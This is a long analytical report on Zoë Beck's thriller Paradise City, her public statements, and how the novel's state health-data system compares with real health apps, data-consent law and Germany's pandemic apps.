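# Zoë Beck on technology, data and freedom

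## The novel and the record of Beck's public statements

Zoë Beck, born in the German state of Hesse in 1975, writes thrillers, translates fiction from English, directs dubbing for film and television, and runs a small publishing house. Her book most relevant to this report is *Paradise City* (2020), a thriller about a future Germany where a state health system collects body data from residents and an artificial intelligence evaluates them. Since it appeared, a book fair, a political foundation and a Catholic academy have hosted Beck to read from it or discuss it, and reviewers have treated it as a comment on state surveillance and the Covid-19 pandemic. Beck's own remarks on those subjects are scattered, and many are short.

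In 2013 Beck and Jan Karsten founded CulturBooks, which the Frankfurt Book Fair describes as an independent publisher. It grew out of an online arts magazine and started with e-books, when most German literary houses still treated them as a sideline. It is hard to read Beck's surveillance stories as the work of somebody who simply dislikes computers, since Beck has also staked a business on digital distribution.

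Several of the thrillers centre on a particular technology. *Brixton Hill* was first published in December 2013. According to Suhrkamp's *Brixton Hill* (2024), the publisher's page for the reissue, it begins when the power and air conditioning fail in a London tower, the exits lock and smoke pours from the vents. A woman jumps from the fifteenth floor, and police then arrest her friend, the event manager Emma Vine, on a charge of hacking the building's control systems. *Die Lieferantin* ("The Supplier", 2017) is set in a near-future London where customers order drugs through an app and drones deliver them. In *Paradise City*, published three years later, drones carry medicine for the state. In *Memoria* (2023) the conflict is over memory. Harriet, who once hoped to be a concert pianist, rescues a woman from a forest fire and afterwards has memories that do not fit the life she thought she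 had led. The question "who decides what we are allowed to forget?" is the publisher's advertising copy on Suhrkamp's *Memoria*, not a statement by Beck.

*Paradise City* won the German Crime Fiction Prize for 2020. A year later, it won the Politikkrimipreis (political crime novel prize) of the Heinrich Böll Stiftung Baden-Württemberg, a regional foundation close to the Green party.

### The world of *Paradise City*

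Accounts differ on how far in the future the story is set. Anna Karško (2021), in *Dystopia as a mirror to society*, a short recommendation by a literary scholar at the University of Basel, sets it a hundred years ahead. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Utopia, Dystopia and Crime Novel* (2020), the notice for a talk by Beck, places it "only some decades away", and Suhrkamp's blurb for *Paradise City* places it in "the near future". All the accounts describe the country in much the same way. Climate disasters and pandemics have reduced the population, the sea has flooded the coasts, and nature is reclaiming abandoned towns. Berlin is scenery for tourists. The government has moved to Frankfurt, which has grown to cover the whole Rhine-Main region, and most of the remaining Germans live there.

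Justus Sartorius's largely unfavourable 2026 review, *Abgründe des Gesundheitswesens*, gives the most detailed description of the health system, KOS. A smartphone-like device called the Smartcase records its user's movements, activities, and urine and blood values, and sends them to KOS, where an AI evaluates them. Drones then deliver medication. In Sartorius's summary, the patient never has to notice a symptom, see a doctor or ask for anything. This separates KOS from a health app, which reports on the body to the person who chose to install it.

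Beck does not dwell on how such a device would measure somebody's blood values, and the novel's admirers are glad of that. Matthias Schümann of the broadcaster NDR, in a press quotation collected by Suhrkamp, commends her for not annoying the reader with technical detail and for showing the nightmare as ordinary daily life. KOS is therefore a poor guide to what sensors or medical AI will be able to do. It is better read as an arrangement of power: who holds the data, who acts on them, and who has no say.

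The residents do get something in return. Sartorius grants that KOS really improves the quality of life, and describes a city that seems generally prosperous, where relations between the sexes seem to have improved and the conventional family has lost its hold. Karško adds that private cars are gone and everyone in the city is in perfect health. Infrastructure, where it exists, works without fault. Marlen Hobrack, a critic at the weekly *der Freitag* whom the publisher also quotes, sees the book's twist in these benefits: "Evil is rooted in good."

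The benefits come with monitoring of nearly everything a person does, and with physical harm. Sartorius reports that abortions regularly take place in this Germany without the woman's consent, but he does not trace them to any particular decision by the AI. His review therefore does not support citing the novel as a story in which an algorithm orders abortions.

The people outside the system are called the Parallels ("die Parallelen"). In a sentence that Sartorius quotes from page 125, the novel introduces this as the name for people "who did not want to belong". Sartorius doubts whether "want" is the right word in a world that shuts people out. Karško describes the Parallels as people with impairments or chronic diseases whom the government has pushed to the edge of town, where they live without any infrastructure. The two descriptions differ on whether the Parallels chose to live outside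 the system, but they may well be compatible. The German sentence reports what people *called* the Parallels ("so nannte man"), so the narrator may be repeating the city's euphemism for an expulsion without endorsing it. If so, Frankfurt has perfect health partly because the chronically ill live outside the city limits.

Liina, the protagonist, works as a researcher for one of the last news outlets that the state does not own. State agencies dominate the media, and officials try to discredit the independent outlets by pointing out that their money can come only from private donations, some from abroad. Liina's editors send her to the Uckermark, a thinly populated district north-east of Berlin, to check a report that a wild animal has attacked a woman. She thinks the assignment is beneath her because she had been promised a much bigger story. While she is away, her boss nearly dies in a strange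 accident and a colleague who had been working on the big story is murdered. She begins to look into what the two had found.

The two blurbs differ on what Liina first suspects. In the English text on Suhrkamp's page, where her name is "Lina", she believes she has discovered a large-scale trade in health information. In the German text on the retailer jpc's page for *Paradise City*, she believes somebody is covering up a health ministry project. The English text may reflect an earlier version of the plot. The difference matters for judging whether the book criticises companies or the state, since one version begins with a market in data and the other with a ministry. Both blurbs present her first suspicion as mistaken. They hint that someone close to Liina has the power to decide whether almost everyone in the country lives or dies, and that this power is getting out of control. Sartorius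 complains that the ending ties the whole opaque system back to Liina's private relationships. This criticism of the plot also affects how much politics one can draw from it, since a health system that turns deadly because of one person's power raises different questions from one that does so while working as its designers intended.

### What Beck has said, and where

The sentence most easily mistaken for Beck's opinion of algorithms, "Virtually all life is controlled by algorithms", comes from the advertising blurb on Suhrkamp's page, which adds that everyone is fine as long as they ask no questions. Nearly the same words appear in German in zur debatte (2022), the magazine of the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, in a report on an evening with Beck. There they are part of the magazine's plot summary and come before Beck's first recorded remark, but a hasty reader could easily take them for something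 Beck said that night. The title of an interview with Beck on the Book Fair's website, "When algorithms rule our lives", can mislead in the same way. The interview is on a page with crime-fiction reviews by Sabine Schmidt. Editors write headings, so this one is not evidence that Beck thinks algorithms rule anybody's life now.

The following list gives the interviews, talks and broadcasts by date. It includes some that have little to do with data, because they show how thin the record is before 2020.

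| Date | Occasion | What documents it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2013 | Questions and answers for the blog *Denkzeiten* | Text |
| September 2013 to August 2014 | Columns for *LiteraturEN*, a series on the radio station SWR2 | Programme page for the series |
| 20 April 2015 | Conversation on Bayerischer Rundfunk about the thriller *Schwarzblende* | Video |
| August 2020 | *Paradise City* tops the crime fiction list of Deutschlandfunk Kultur and a Frankfurt newspaper | News item about the book |
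| Undated | Interview for the Frankfurt Book Fair | Text in English, on the page with reviews by Schmidt |
| 20 November 2020 | Talk with the novelist Rosa Ribas, Círculo de Bellas Artes, Madrid | Announcement by the Frankfurter Buchmesse |
| 2021 | Reading from *Paradise City* as winner of the Politikkrimipreis | Recording, listed by the Heinrich Böll Stiftung Baden-Württemberg |
| 6 October 2021 | Reading and talk as writer in residence in Tampere, Finland | Announcement, no longer online |
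| 20 July 2022 | Reading and talk with Mara-Daria Cojocaru, Munich | Printed report in zur debatte |

The SWR2 columns could be the most interesting of the lost material. The station gives the series to a different author each year, and Beck's turn began three months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about mass surveillance by American intelligence. She may have written about them, but a programme page doesn't establish whether she did. The Deutschlandfunk Kultur item from the summer of 2020 is about the book's rank, and in its headline the broadcaster labels the novel a "Deutschland-Dystopie".

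The organisers of the Madrid event advertised a conversation about how the two novelists research their books and construct intrigue, and what they have in common. This suggests that the evening was about craft, with climate change and the Frankfurt megacity as the setting. Announcements are weak evidence even of a talk's subject, and listing this event among Beck's statements on surveillance would be rash. The Tampere announcement mentions only a reading and a conversation.

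A recording of the 2021 prize reading exists, but a reading consists mostly of passages from the novel. When Beck reads a passage in which a character defends or curses KOS, the opinion is the character's. Only remarks made between the passages would count as Beck's own.

The Munich evening is therefore the live event best documented in print. The Academy held it as part of a conference on whether the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age of human influence on the planet, can turn out well. About fifty people came and another twenty or so watched online. Beck read from the novel and then talked with Cojocaru, a poet and philosopher who had helped to organise the conference. zur debatte quotes three of Beck's remarks directly. One is about method: "Cracks open up in every world, and those interest me." The other two are about the pressure on people to optimise themselves and the effect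 a novelist can hope to have on readers. Everything else is paraphrase. German marks reported speech with a special verb form, so readers of the original can tell Beck's views from the magazine's own statements, but this distinction is easily lost in English translation.

In the paraphrased part, Beck says that nobody can write fiction any more without carrying climate change forward, and that the novels take up current themes and continue them, in good directions as well as bad. None of the remarks the magazine attributes to Beck mentions an algorithm, a technology company or a state health system, which appear only in its plot summary, if at all. The report is good evidence that Beck distrusts self-optimisation and takes a modest view of what fiction can do, but it is not evidence of a position on data protection law, a named company or medical AI. Because it covers one evening in 2022,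 it also cannot show whether Beck thought the same when *Brixton Hill* came out nine years earlier.

Later material adds few statements by Beck herself. The publisher's pages for *Memoria* and for the 2024 reissue of *Brixton Hill* consist of plot summary, biography and praise. Beck also has a website, which includes a list of translations, and she published a short non-fiction book on depression in 2021. Sartorius's review reports one public statement, that Beck had conceived the novel and written part of it before Covid-19, but he does not give the date or occasion.

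## Health apps, companies and the state

Beck's closest remark to the subject of health apps, made in Munich on 20 July 2022, was about the pressure on people to optimise themselves. Many health apps appeal to people's wish to do so, but Beck was talking about a social pressure. None of Beck's other dated remarks in print seems to deal with businesses that collect data, or with a state that makes care depend on data. The Frankfurt Book Fair's interview is undated, so it cannot show whether Beck's views changed over time.

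The same gap exists for generative AI, software that writes or translates text on request. Beck has good reason to hold a view on it, as a publisher, a dubbing director and the German translator of Sally Rooney. But the latest of the dated talks took place four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so her views before and after the release can't be compared. Her position can't be derived from the novel either, because its AI evaluates blood values and doesn't show what she thinks of machine translation.

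### Self-tracking, selling data and governing with it

Discussions of "surveillance" easily conflate situations that differ in who wants the data and why. A runner who records their pulse wants to learn about their own body. A company that receives the recording wants to make money from it. A state might use it to decide what care the runner gets.

Self-tracking is only one function of health apps. Scherenberg's *Gesundheits-Apps* divides them into apps for health promotion, prevention and medicine, with functions that range from information and record-keeping to AI-assisted analysis. In principle, somebody can count steps for years without anyone else seeing the number. Beck's Munich remark applies even then, because pressure to optimise oneself doesn't require surveillance. The subtitle of Nosthoff and Maschewski's *Die Gesellschaft der Wearables* (2019), a book about devices worn on the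 body, puts "digital seduction" before "social control". Its chapter titles go from "the better self" through "the better other" to "the better we", and the last has the alternative title "controlled freedom". The pressure Beck described could plausibly develop in the same order. A person buys a watch to get fitter, friends and employers come to expect the same, and not measuring begins to look like negligence. KOS has little need for this gradual process, since it monitors all residents anyway.

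The standard term for the company's side of the matter is surveillance capitalism, coined by the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff. It means an economy in which companies sell predictions made from records of people's behaviour. The raw material is behavioural surplus, Zuboff's term for the data a company takes beyond what it needs to provide the service. Health apps are one of her main examples. In *Health tracking apps and surveillance capitalism*, an extract from her book on the subject, Zuboff (2020) counts more than 100,000 such apps on Google's and Apple's platforms by 2016, twice as many as two years earlier.

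The extract relies heavily on two investigations from 2016. In one, researchers at the University of Toronto and the nonprofit Open Effect examined nine fitness trackers. All but two of the apps sent every fitness event the user logged to the company's servers, and some continuously sent the user's exact position, though the tracker did not need it to work. The researchers also looked at the Bluetooth address, a number that lets nearby equipment recognise a particular phone. If the number never changes, a shop can follow a customer around a mall, or an insurer can check whether somebody keeps to an exercise plan. Only Apple's device changed the number at random intervals.

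The other investigation covered 211 Android apps for people with diabetes. Installing one authorised it to collect and modify sensitive information. Of these apps, 64 per cent could modify or delete the user's information, 27 per cent could gather location data, and 11 per cent could activate the camera. These figures seem to describe what the apps had permission to do, not what they did. The findings on sharing are more damaging. Among apps without a privacy policy, 76 per cent shared sensitive information with third parties. Among apps with one, 79 per cent did, and the policy disclosed it in only about half of those cases. The three-point gap means little with samples of this size, but patients gained no visible protection from reading the policy before choosing an app.

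Zuboff thinks the business model requires these practices, so she does not put them down to carelessness. In her view, privacy is a cost to these companies, much as a ban on child labour was to early factory owners. She therefore wants laws and expects nothing from voluntary guidelines like those American regulators issued in 2016. Her own evidence suggests that her claim about the business model is a little too strong. Apple did protect the Bluetooth address, so a company can sell a health device without exposing it. But Apple earns much of its money from the device itself, and a firm that gives its app away has to earn money some other way. The figures are also ten years old and come mostly from North America, where health privacy law did not cover most such apps and was weaker on paper than European law is.

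Data that a company collects can still end up with a state. The German digital-rights outlet netzpolitik, on its topic page *Schlagwort: Gesundheits-Apps*, reports on a research project that found period and pregnancy apps passing on highly sensitive data. The recipients included Facebook and possibly American law enforcement. Mozilla called the results "gloomy". Several US states have banned abortion, so a record of a missed period could become evidence. Users gave this data to apps they chose themselves, so the state didn't need to build a KOS to make this possible.

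In *Paradise City*, the state runs the health system, KOS. KOS can act on patients directly, for instance by sending medicine, so it does not need to sell predictions about them to advertisers. This is better described as algorithmic control, which means using automated decisions based on people's data to steer what they may do or receive. Sartorius places the novel among Beck's thrillers about conflicts in the platform economy, the business of companies that bring buyers and sellers together online. That label fits the drug-ordering app in *Die Lieferantin* much better than a health system that he himself says belongs to the government.

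The publisher's blurbs, which are not statements by Beck, have the same ambiguity. In Suhrkamp's English blurb, Liina first suspects a trade in health data, which sounds like Zuboff's subject. The German blurb, which the book site LoveReading also uses for the audiobook, points to a health ministry. The English blurb appears on a page listing foreign rights sales to publishers in Russia, Norway, Finland and Latvia. Perhaps someone thought that a trade in data would need less explaining abroad than a German ministry.

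In her own dated statements, Beck criticises the pressure to improve oneself, and the novel depicts a state that watches its residents' bodies. The company that profits from health data is the most familiar of the three in real life but has the weakest connection to Beck. It appears in the English blurb as a mistaken suspicion.

### Whether acceptance is free

Descriptions of the novel suggest an argument about freedom. Beck does not make it in any of the dated remarks, and what follows is a reconstruction:

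1. Monitoring brings people real benefits.
2. People accept monitoring because of these benefits.
3. Once refusing costs a person care or standing, that person's acceptance is no longer free.
4. In the novel's Frankfurt, refusing costs people both.

If all four claims are true, the residents have not freely accepted KOS, even if they are content. The claims about benefits, acceptance and the consequences of refusal rely on critics' and the publisher's descriptions of the novel. The principle about when acceptance stops being free is a moral claim that the plot can illustrate but not prove.

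The benefits have the best support, since even Sartorius, who dislikes the book, accepts them. But the city's perfect health is poor evidence for KOS if the chronically ill live elsewhere. Measuring the effect of KOS would require following the same people before and after its introduction, including those who now live outside the city.

It is less clear that the residents accept monitoring because of what they get from it. Sartorius complains that the novel has no grey areas and that anyone with halfway liberal views would reject its world from the first page. If he is right, the bargain is never tempting enough to make the residents' acceptance of it interesting. But he is describing a reader's reaction, and readers know more than the residents. By page 15, readers have learned who controls the news. A resident who gets medicine by drone and news from the state may see very little to object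 to.

That suggests the residents' acceptance was flawed for a reason unrelated to what they would lose by refusing. People cannot agree to what they do not know about. Users of the diabetes apps were in a similar position when a privacy policy didn't mention that the app shared their data. Their consent was defective even though they could have deleted the app without losing any entitlement to treatment.

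The principle about refusal resembles one in European law. According to the recitals of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and it is unlikely to be free where a public authority has much more power than the individual. Taken literally, though, the principle about refusal covers too many cases. A driver who refuses an eye test gets no licence, but few people would conclude that licensed drivers took the test under duress.

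The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* distinguishes threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves a person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if accepting it leaves the person better off. Some German health insurers pay bonuses for healthy behaviour, which members can prove with data from an app or tracker. Members who decline keep full insurance, so this looks like an offer. It looks less like one if the insurer finances the bonus by raising everybody's contributions, because members who keep their data to themselves then pay for those who share. Making medical treatment depend on people's data is a threat if they already have a right to that treatment. The principle should therefore be that acceptance stops being free when refusal deprives people of something they were entitled to and cannot reasonably do without.

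The Parallels are the obvious test of this argument, and the result depends on how they came to live outside. If they refused to join, as the novel's phrase "did not want to belong" suggests, they lost infrastructure, and presumably much of their medical care, because they said no. The argument then works as intended, since everyone in the city can see what happens to people who refuse. But Karško describes the Parallels as people with impairments or chronic diseases whom the government pushed out. On that reading, they did not turn KOS down. They were wronged by being excluded, and a better consent form would not have helped, because cooperating does not cure a chronic disease.

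Nordsieck (2020) interviewed the gender scholar Ute Kalender and the filmmaker Aljoscha Weskott about Germany's planned contact-tracing app. The interview's title, *Es gibt viele Menschen, die keine digitale Spur hinterlassen können oder wollen*, refers to the many people who "cannot or do not want to" leave a digital trace. The novel's sentence about the Parallels mentions only people who do not want to, which makes exclusion look like a lifestyle choice.

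The argument also does not cover the abortions performed without the woman's consent. They do not seem to be a punishment for refusing to be monitored, and women who obey may not be safe from them. An argument about free acceptance explains what is wrong with the comfortable life in Frankfurt, but the worst things in the novel happen to people who were never asked to accept them.

Defenders of monitoring have a serious reply. Monitoring can save lives, and refusing it burdens other people. A blood sugar sensor can wake a diabetic patient before a dangerous low at night. Somebody who refuses early detection may later need more expensive treatment, and everyone who pays into the same insurance shares the cost. If whole groups refuse, researchers also learn less about their diseases. Defenders ask why people who share their data should bear these burdens for people who don't.

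The reply works against anyone who thinks that refusing must never have a downside. Sartorius cites *Gekränkte Freiheit* (2022), in which Carolin Amlinger and Oliver Nachtwey describe people who deeply distrust all state action and feel that their personal freedom and control over their own health are under constant threat. Amlinger and Nachtwey trace this attitude to decades of politics that treated individual autonomy as unconditional. Sartorius regrets that *Paradise City* does not address it. A defence of refusal that relied on the same unconditional autonomy would have nothing to offer the other contributors.

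But the reply justifies only part of what KOS does. The life-saving case supports measuring blood sugar, but it gives the state no reason to record everywhere the patient goes. The Toronto researchers concluded that the location data trackers sent had no apparent benefit for the user. They also found that people could feed the trackers false data, which makes them a poor basis for rewards or penalties. The more serious problem is that the concern about costs also applies to people who share their data. A chronically ill patient who shares every reading costs the other contributors far more than a healthy person who shares none. If costs to others could justify withholding care, they would justify withholding it from the sick first, and the result would be the Parallels as Karško describes them. Anyone who wants to charge people for refusing to share data would therefore first need to guarantee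 everyone treatment, regardless of their health or what they disclose.

### Digital health in Germany since 2025

German law gives a guarantee of roughly this kind. Statutory health insurance can pay for certain health apps, as Scherenberg notes, under the name *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, or DiGA. A doctor or psychotherapist prescribes the app, or the insurer approves it on proof of a diagnosis, and the patient is free to decline. Until the end of 2024, patients also had to ask for an electronic patient record. Since January 2025 the statutory insurers, which cover roughly nine in ten residents, have set one up for every member who does not object, and since October 2025 doctors and hospitals have had to use it. Members can still object later, have the record deleted, or block access to it. The Social Code forbids anyone to favour or disadvantage them for granting or refusing access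 to their data. Members who refuse therefore keep their entitlement to care, but they have to actively object, and those who have never heard of the record are counted as having accepted it.

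## The pandemic and whether fiction can warn

*Paradise City* came out on 22 June 2020, according to a French sample translation from Suhrkamp. Six days earlier, the German government had released the Corona-Warn-App, which told people when they had been near someone who later tested positive. Germans had spent the spring arguing about whether such an app was safe to install, so a thriller about phones that report people's health to the state looked like a comment on the news.

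Beck did not plan the book as a pandemic novel, according to Sartorius, who reports a public statement by Beck that the idea and part of the text are older than the pandemic. The statement is second-hand, but the dates support it. Doctors confirmed Germany's first infection in late January 2020, and a novel published in June is usually finished by early spring. A critic at the broadcaster rbb, whom Suhrkamp quotes, assumed the same and found the book more topical than Beck "could have fathomed" while writing it. Still, Beck may have written some of it after the virus was in the news, so the pandemics in the novel's backstory could be a late addition. Even if they were there from the start, they hardly make the book a prediction, since epidemiologists had expected a pandemic for years.

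None of Beck's dated remarks in print seems to mention the tracing app, the lockdowns or any other pandemic measure. Beck may have commented on them elsewhere, for instance on Beck's website, but until such a comment is found, there is no basis for saying whether Beck supported or opposed the apps.

### Two pandemic apps and KOS

In April 2020 the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health agency, asked people to wash their hands, keep their distance and donate data, which meant voluntarily giving a public body their own data for research. They could do this through an app called Corona-Datenspende, which sent readings from a fitness tracker or smartwatch to the institute's server. According to the health researcher Monika Urban (2021), in *„Toll. Ich bin froh dabei zu sein“*, the app could send the user's postcode, age, height, sex, weight, pulse, heart rate variability, stress,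 temperature and blood pressure. What it actually sent depended on the device and on what the user agreed to. People downloaded the app 100,000 times in the first 24 hours and more than 500,000 times by early July.

The institute wanted to draw a fever map of Germany that would reveal outbreaks early and give some idea of how many infections went unreported. Most watches cannot take a reliable temperature, but fever makes the heart beat faster, so the algorithm looked for a resting pulse above the user's normal level. It also used movement data, because running raises the pulse too, and could use data on how long and how well the user had slept.

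A pulse is only "above normal" in comparison with the same person's earlier readings. To link those readings, the institute identified each user by a number instead of a name and kept that number the same over long periods. The data were therefore only pseudonymous, since anonymous data would have no link between one day's pulse and the next. Somebody who knows a donor's postcode, age, height and sleeping hours might still work out whose number it is.

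A raised resting pulse is a poor sign of Covid-19 in one person, since a bad night's sleep or a few drinks can also raise it. Across thousands of people in a region, many of these disturbances cancel out, and Urban considers the approach sensible given early studies. KOS sends medicine to individuals, so a false alarm would have consequences that an error on a fever map does not.

The Datenspende also depended on private companies, which were already collecting the pulse readings that the state asked people to donate. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, pointed out in April 2020 that for most devices the institute's server fetched the data from the manufacturer's cloud. One reviewer whom Urban quotes would have liked to take part but refused because he did not trust the manufacturers with his health data.

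The tracing app needed no body data. According to Nordsieck's interview, it used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to record which phones had been close to each other. Each phone broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes and stored the codes it received from others. A user who tested positive could release their own codes, and every other phone then downloaded the list and compared it with the codes it had stored. Because the phones made this comparison themselves, no authority learned who had met whom. France, Poland and the Czech Republic were planning to keep the contacts on central servers, and netzpolitik warned that this could expose a person's whole network of contacts.

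A case in Mainz in late 2021 shows why it matters where data is stored. Investigators looking for witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant obtained guest data from Luca, a private check-in app that stored data centrally. Prosecutors later conceded that they had no legal basis for this. The Corona-Warn-App had no such list for them to request, because its contact log was decentralised.

| | KOS | Corona-Datenspende | Corona-Warn-App |
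|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitor and treat each resident | Map fever by region | Warn people after risky contacts |
| Compulsion | Monitors nearly everyone | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Storage | Central, in the state's system | Central, on the institute's server | Contacts on users' own phones |
| Cost of refusing | Life without infrastructure, if the Parallels did refuse | None | No warnings from the app |

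The Datenspende resembles KOS more closely, because it sent body measurements to a central public server. The novel and the real apps differ greatly in compulsion, but perhaps not completely. In the opening chapter, which Suhrkamp has published as an extract, a screen in a doctor's waiting room displays reasons for patients to have a health chip implanted, so the state is presumably not yet forcing everyone to have one.

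The filmmaker Aljoscha Weskott, one of the two people Nordsieck interviewed, feared that the tracing app would stop being voluntary once other people could see who used it, or once some privilege depended on using it. China already had such a system, in which a health code on the phone showed green for free movement, yellow for one week of quarantine and red for two.

Ute Kalender, the gender scholar in the same conversation, was more concerned about people who would never have the app. Refugees and people without papers may have good reasons to avoid any registration, and homeless people often cannot afford a suitable phone. Kalender expected that others might mistake their digital invisibility for a danger to public health, so that they would be penalised for not taking part even though no law required it. Kalender's proposed remedies included free devices for everyone, which would help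 those who cannot take part, and irrevocable access to rights and resources for refugees who use the app. The second proposal seems to work against the first aim, since it would put pressure on the people who have most reason to stay invisible.

In Germany, the app did not become a pass like China's. The 2021 entry rules required proof of vaccination, recovery or a test, but people could show it on paper. The government ended the app's warnings in spring 2023. Weskott did not think the pandemic was a laboratory for a permanent state of emergency, and so far he has been right about that.

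### How a story could warn

*Paradise City* can warn people about systems like these only if it extends a tendency that exists, readers recognise that tendency around them, and they judge or behave differently as a result. A novel fails as a warning if its readers recognise everything in it but carry on as before.

In Munich, Beck said that novels continue current themes, in good directions as well as bad. This matches the idea that fiction extends real tendencies, though a theme continued in a good direction is not a warning. Beck was modest about the effect a novelist can hope to have on readers, so it would be unfair to quote Beck as claiming that dystopias keep societies from going wrong.

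Some of the novel's characters are more hopeful. Liina works for Gallus, an agency that checks news from state sources, and much of what it uncovers comes to nothing. Its staff tell themselves every day that convincing a single person is enough, because next time it will be more. They are talking about journalism, so we can only guess whether Beck believes the same about fiction.

Other German-language novelists have been more explicit. Juli Zeh's *Corpus Delicti* (2009) is set in a state that makes healthy living its citizens' highest duty. Asked whether the book is a utopia or a dystopia, Zeh (2024) explains that she wanted to capture the motives and fears of the present, not to imagine the future. Setting the plot in the future gave her more freedom and let her exaggerate. On this view, it makes more sense to judge a dystopia by how accurately it describes its own time than to check it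 against later events.

The Austrian thriller writer Marc Elsberg sees his task as drawing attention to neglected risks without opposing progress. His *Blackout* (2012) describes a collapse of Europe's power grid, and in *Zero* (2014) a company advises people on how to live in exchange for their data. Elsberg's aim is easier to test than Zeh's, because a neglected risk has to be both real and underrated. *Blackout* meets this standard reasonably well. The German parliament's office of technology assessment had published a study in 2011 of what a long power cut would do, but few people read such studies. *Paradise City* meets it less well, though not through any fault of Beck's. Some readers may have neglected data protection when she began the book, but by June 2020 talk shows were discussing where a phone should store its Bluetooth contacts.

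Fear of a future can also calm people. In *Fiktion und Prävention*, a podcast episode from the literary research institute ZfL Berlin, Johannes Becker presents his 2026 book on fiction and prevention. He finds that recent novels and films often name and imagine a disaster in order to avert it. In one text he discusses, this comes close to the magical belief that imagining a disaster will keep it from ever happening. Such stories can relieve people by turning a vague risk into something they can recount and grasp, but a reader who feels relieved has less reason to act.

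### Sartorius's objections

Sartorius doubts that *Paradise City* makes readers think, because a world without grey areas repels any liberal reader from page one. He contrasts the book with the work of Ursula K. Le Guin and the German novelist Dietmar Dath, who in his view break down the strict division between utopia and dystopia. A writer can do this by describing parts of a world in different kinds of language, reversing perspectives, or running several worlds side by side. Sartorius finds none of this in Beck's book, and he thinks its prose is too conventional and its structure needlessly confusing. Some chapters are named after characters but sound like the rest, and the dialogue makes the characters flat.

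This objection is about more than style, since readers who condemn a world at once never have to ask whether they would have gone along with it. But it is hard to reconcile with Sartorius's admission that KOS improves people's lives, which gives even liberal readers something to weigh. His argument would be stronger if he said that no improvement in comfort could make up for the forced abortions.

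The opening chapter is also more ambiguous than Sartorius allows. The medical assistant in the waiting room is over fifty and looks younger and healthier than three village men in their early thirties. The doctor treats a huge rural area by video, which is better than no doctor. When Liina remarks that people are so well looked after nowadays, the doctor's face changes slightly, and Liina concludes that the doctor is more critical of the system than she admits. Liina has a surgical scar between her breasts and says she takes a low dose of immunosuppressants. She lies about other things in this conversation, but the scar is real, and she seems to need the medicine of the state she investigates. One chapter cannot show what Beck makes of this in the remaining 260 pages, and Sartorius may be right that it is too little.

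His other main objection concerns the pandemic. Thrillers are the most widely read books in Germany, he writes, so one about a health autocracy could have reached and unsettled people who distrusted everything the state did. The form would have suited this purpose, because a thriller can leave readers unsure whom to believe and doesn't need a case that a detective can solve. Sartorius also recalls Walter Benjamin's idea that detective stories were originally about how an individual's traces disappear in the crowd of a big city. A megacity that tracks every movement would have been an ideal setting for developing this idea, but crowds rarely appear in the book, and the plot ends among Liina's own circle.

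It is a little unfair to expect a novel from June 2020 to analyse the following two years. Beck had written part of the book before there was any pandemic policy to distrust, and the study of libertarian resentment that Sartorius judges it by appeared in 2022. Yet the opening chapter gives his criticism some support that he does not mention, because the government in it does lie. The agriculture ministry blames wild boar for a failed harvest after neglecting to water the fields, and the state news reports a jackal attack that Liina thinks is entirely made up. A reader who believed in 2020 that the authorities were inventing infection figures would find nothing in the chapter to challenge that belief.

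The chapter does, however, separate checking from mere distrust. Most residents shrug that everybody lies anyway, and they see no reason to investigate while life is good. Their cynicism suits the government very well. Liina instead travels to the Uckermark, films the witness and asks him which animal he saw, and he points to a picture of a fox. That is a sensible model for a suspicious reader, even if Beck does not develop it as Sartorius would have liked.

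Karško judges the book by a different standard and finds that it succeeds. For her, a good futuristic thriller follows a tendency already visible in the present to its logical conclusion and so holds up a critical mirror to society. The comparison with the Datenspende partly supports her, since a public institute was already receiving body data when the book appeared, though only from volunteers. Karško also writes that she loves to curl up on the sofa with a dystopia, and that the eerier the story is, the more it draws her in. She does not say whether recognising such a tendency in fiction changes how she treats her own data.

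On its page for the Politikkrimipreis, the Heinrich Böll Stiftung Baden-Württemberg calls *Paradise City* the best German-language socio-political crime novel of 2021 but gives no reasons, so the prize is little help in judging whether fiction can warn. The foundation does give a reason for the 2025 winner, Marc-Uwe Kling's *Views*, saying that it shows how algorithms shape reality and endanger democracy, but that reason should not be assumed to apply to Beck's book.

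### Whether readers change their minds

Evidence of a novel's influence has to come from its readers, since prizes show only what juries value and sales only what people buy. Among German health dystopias, the best-known case is Zeh's *Corpus Delicti*, now a set text in many German states. In *Deutungen zum Roman „Corpus Delicti“*, Zeh (2024) mentions a growing number of letters from pupils who are stirred up by classroom discussions or cannot accept a teacher's interpretation. Zeh answers questions like theirs in *Fragen zu ›Corpus Delicti‹*, an invented interview. The letters show that the novel provokes some readers, but people who write to an author are not typical, and they can be stirred up without changing their minds.

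The Irish Times' *German author defends dystopian ‘health dictatorship’ novel with Covid-19 parallels* describes how the book found new readers in spring 2020 among opponents of the lockdown, including conspiracy theorists. They saw it as a foretaste of what a second wave would bring, and its heroine, who revokes her trust in a state that claims to know what is good for her, became a symbol for them. Zeh distanced herself from the conspiracy theorists and insisted that temporarily suspending some rights had not undermined German democracy. She also said the book's warnings about a health dictatorship were still valid, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* accused her of failing to adapt to reality.

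These protesters recognised something in the novel, but it probably did not convert them, since they seem to have adopted it after turning against the measures. Their example also shows that such recognition can be mistaken. A lockdown that parliaments and courts can end differs from a state that puts citizens on trial for missing sleep reports. If a reader of *Paradise City* had refused the Corona-Warn-App because it looked like KOS, the novel would have changed that person's conduct, but for a bad reason.

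Knowing about a danger may also change very little. Urban interviewed ten users of the Datenspende and analysed 200 of its reviews in Google's app store. Many considered their data sensitive and thought that misuse was possible, so a dystopia would have told them little that was new. Some donated their data anyway because they wanted to help, others because they saw themselves as fighting the virus. One reviewer mentioned the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, but gave the institute the benefit of the doubt. Another remarked that Google knew everything already. The sample is small and leans towards middle-aged men who were comfortable with technology, so it shows that people can reason this way but not how many do.

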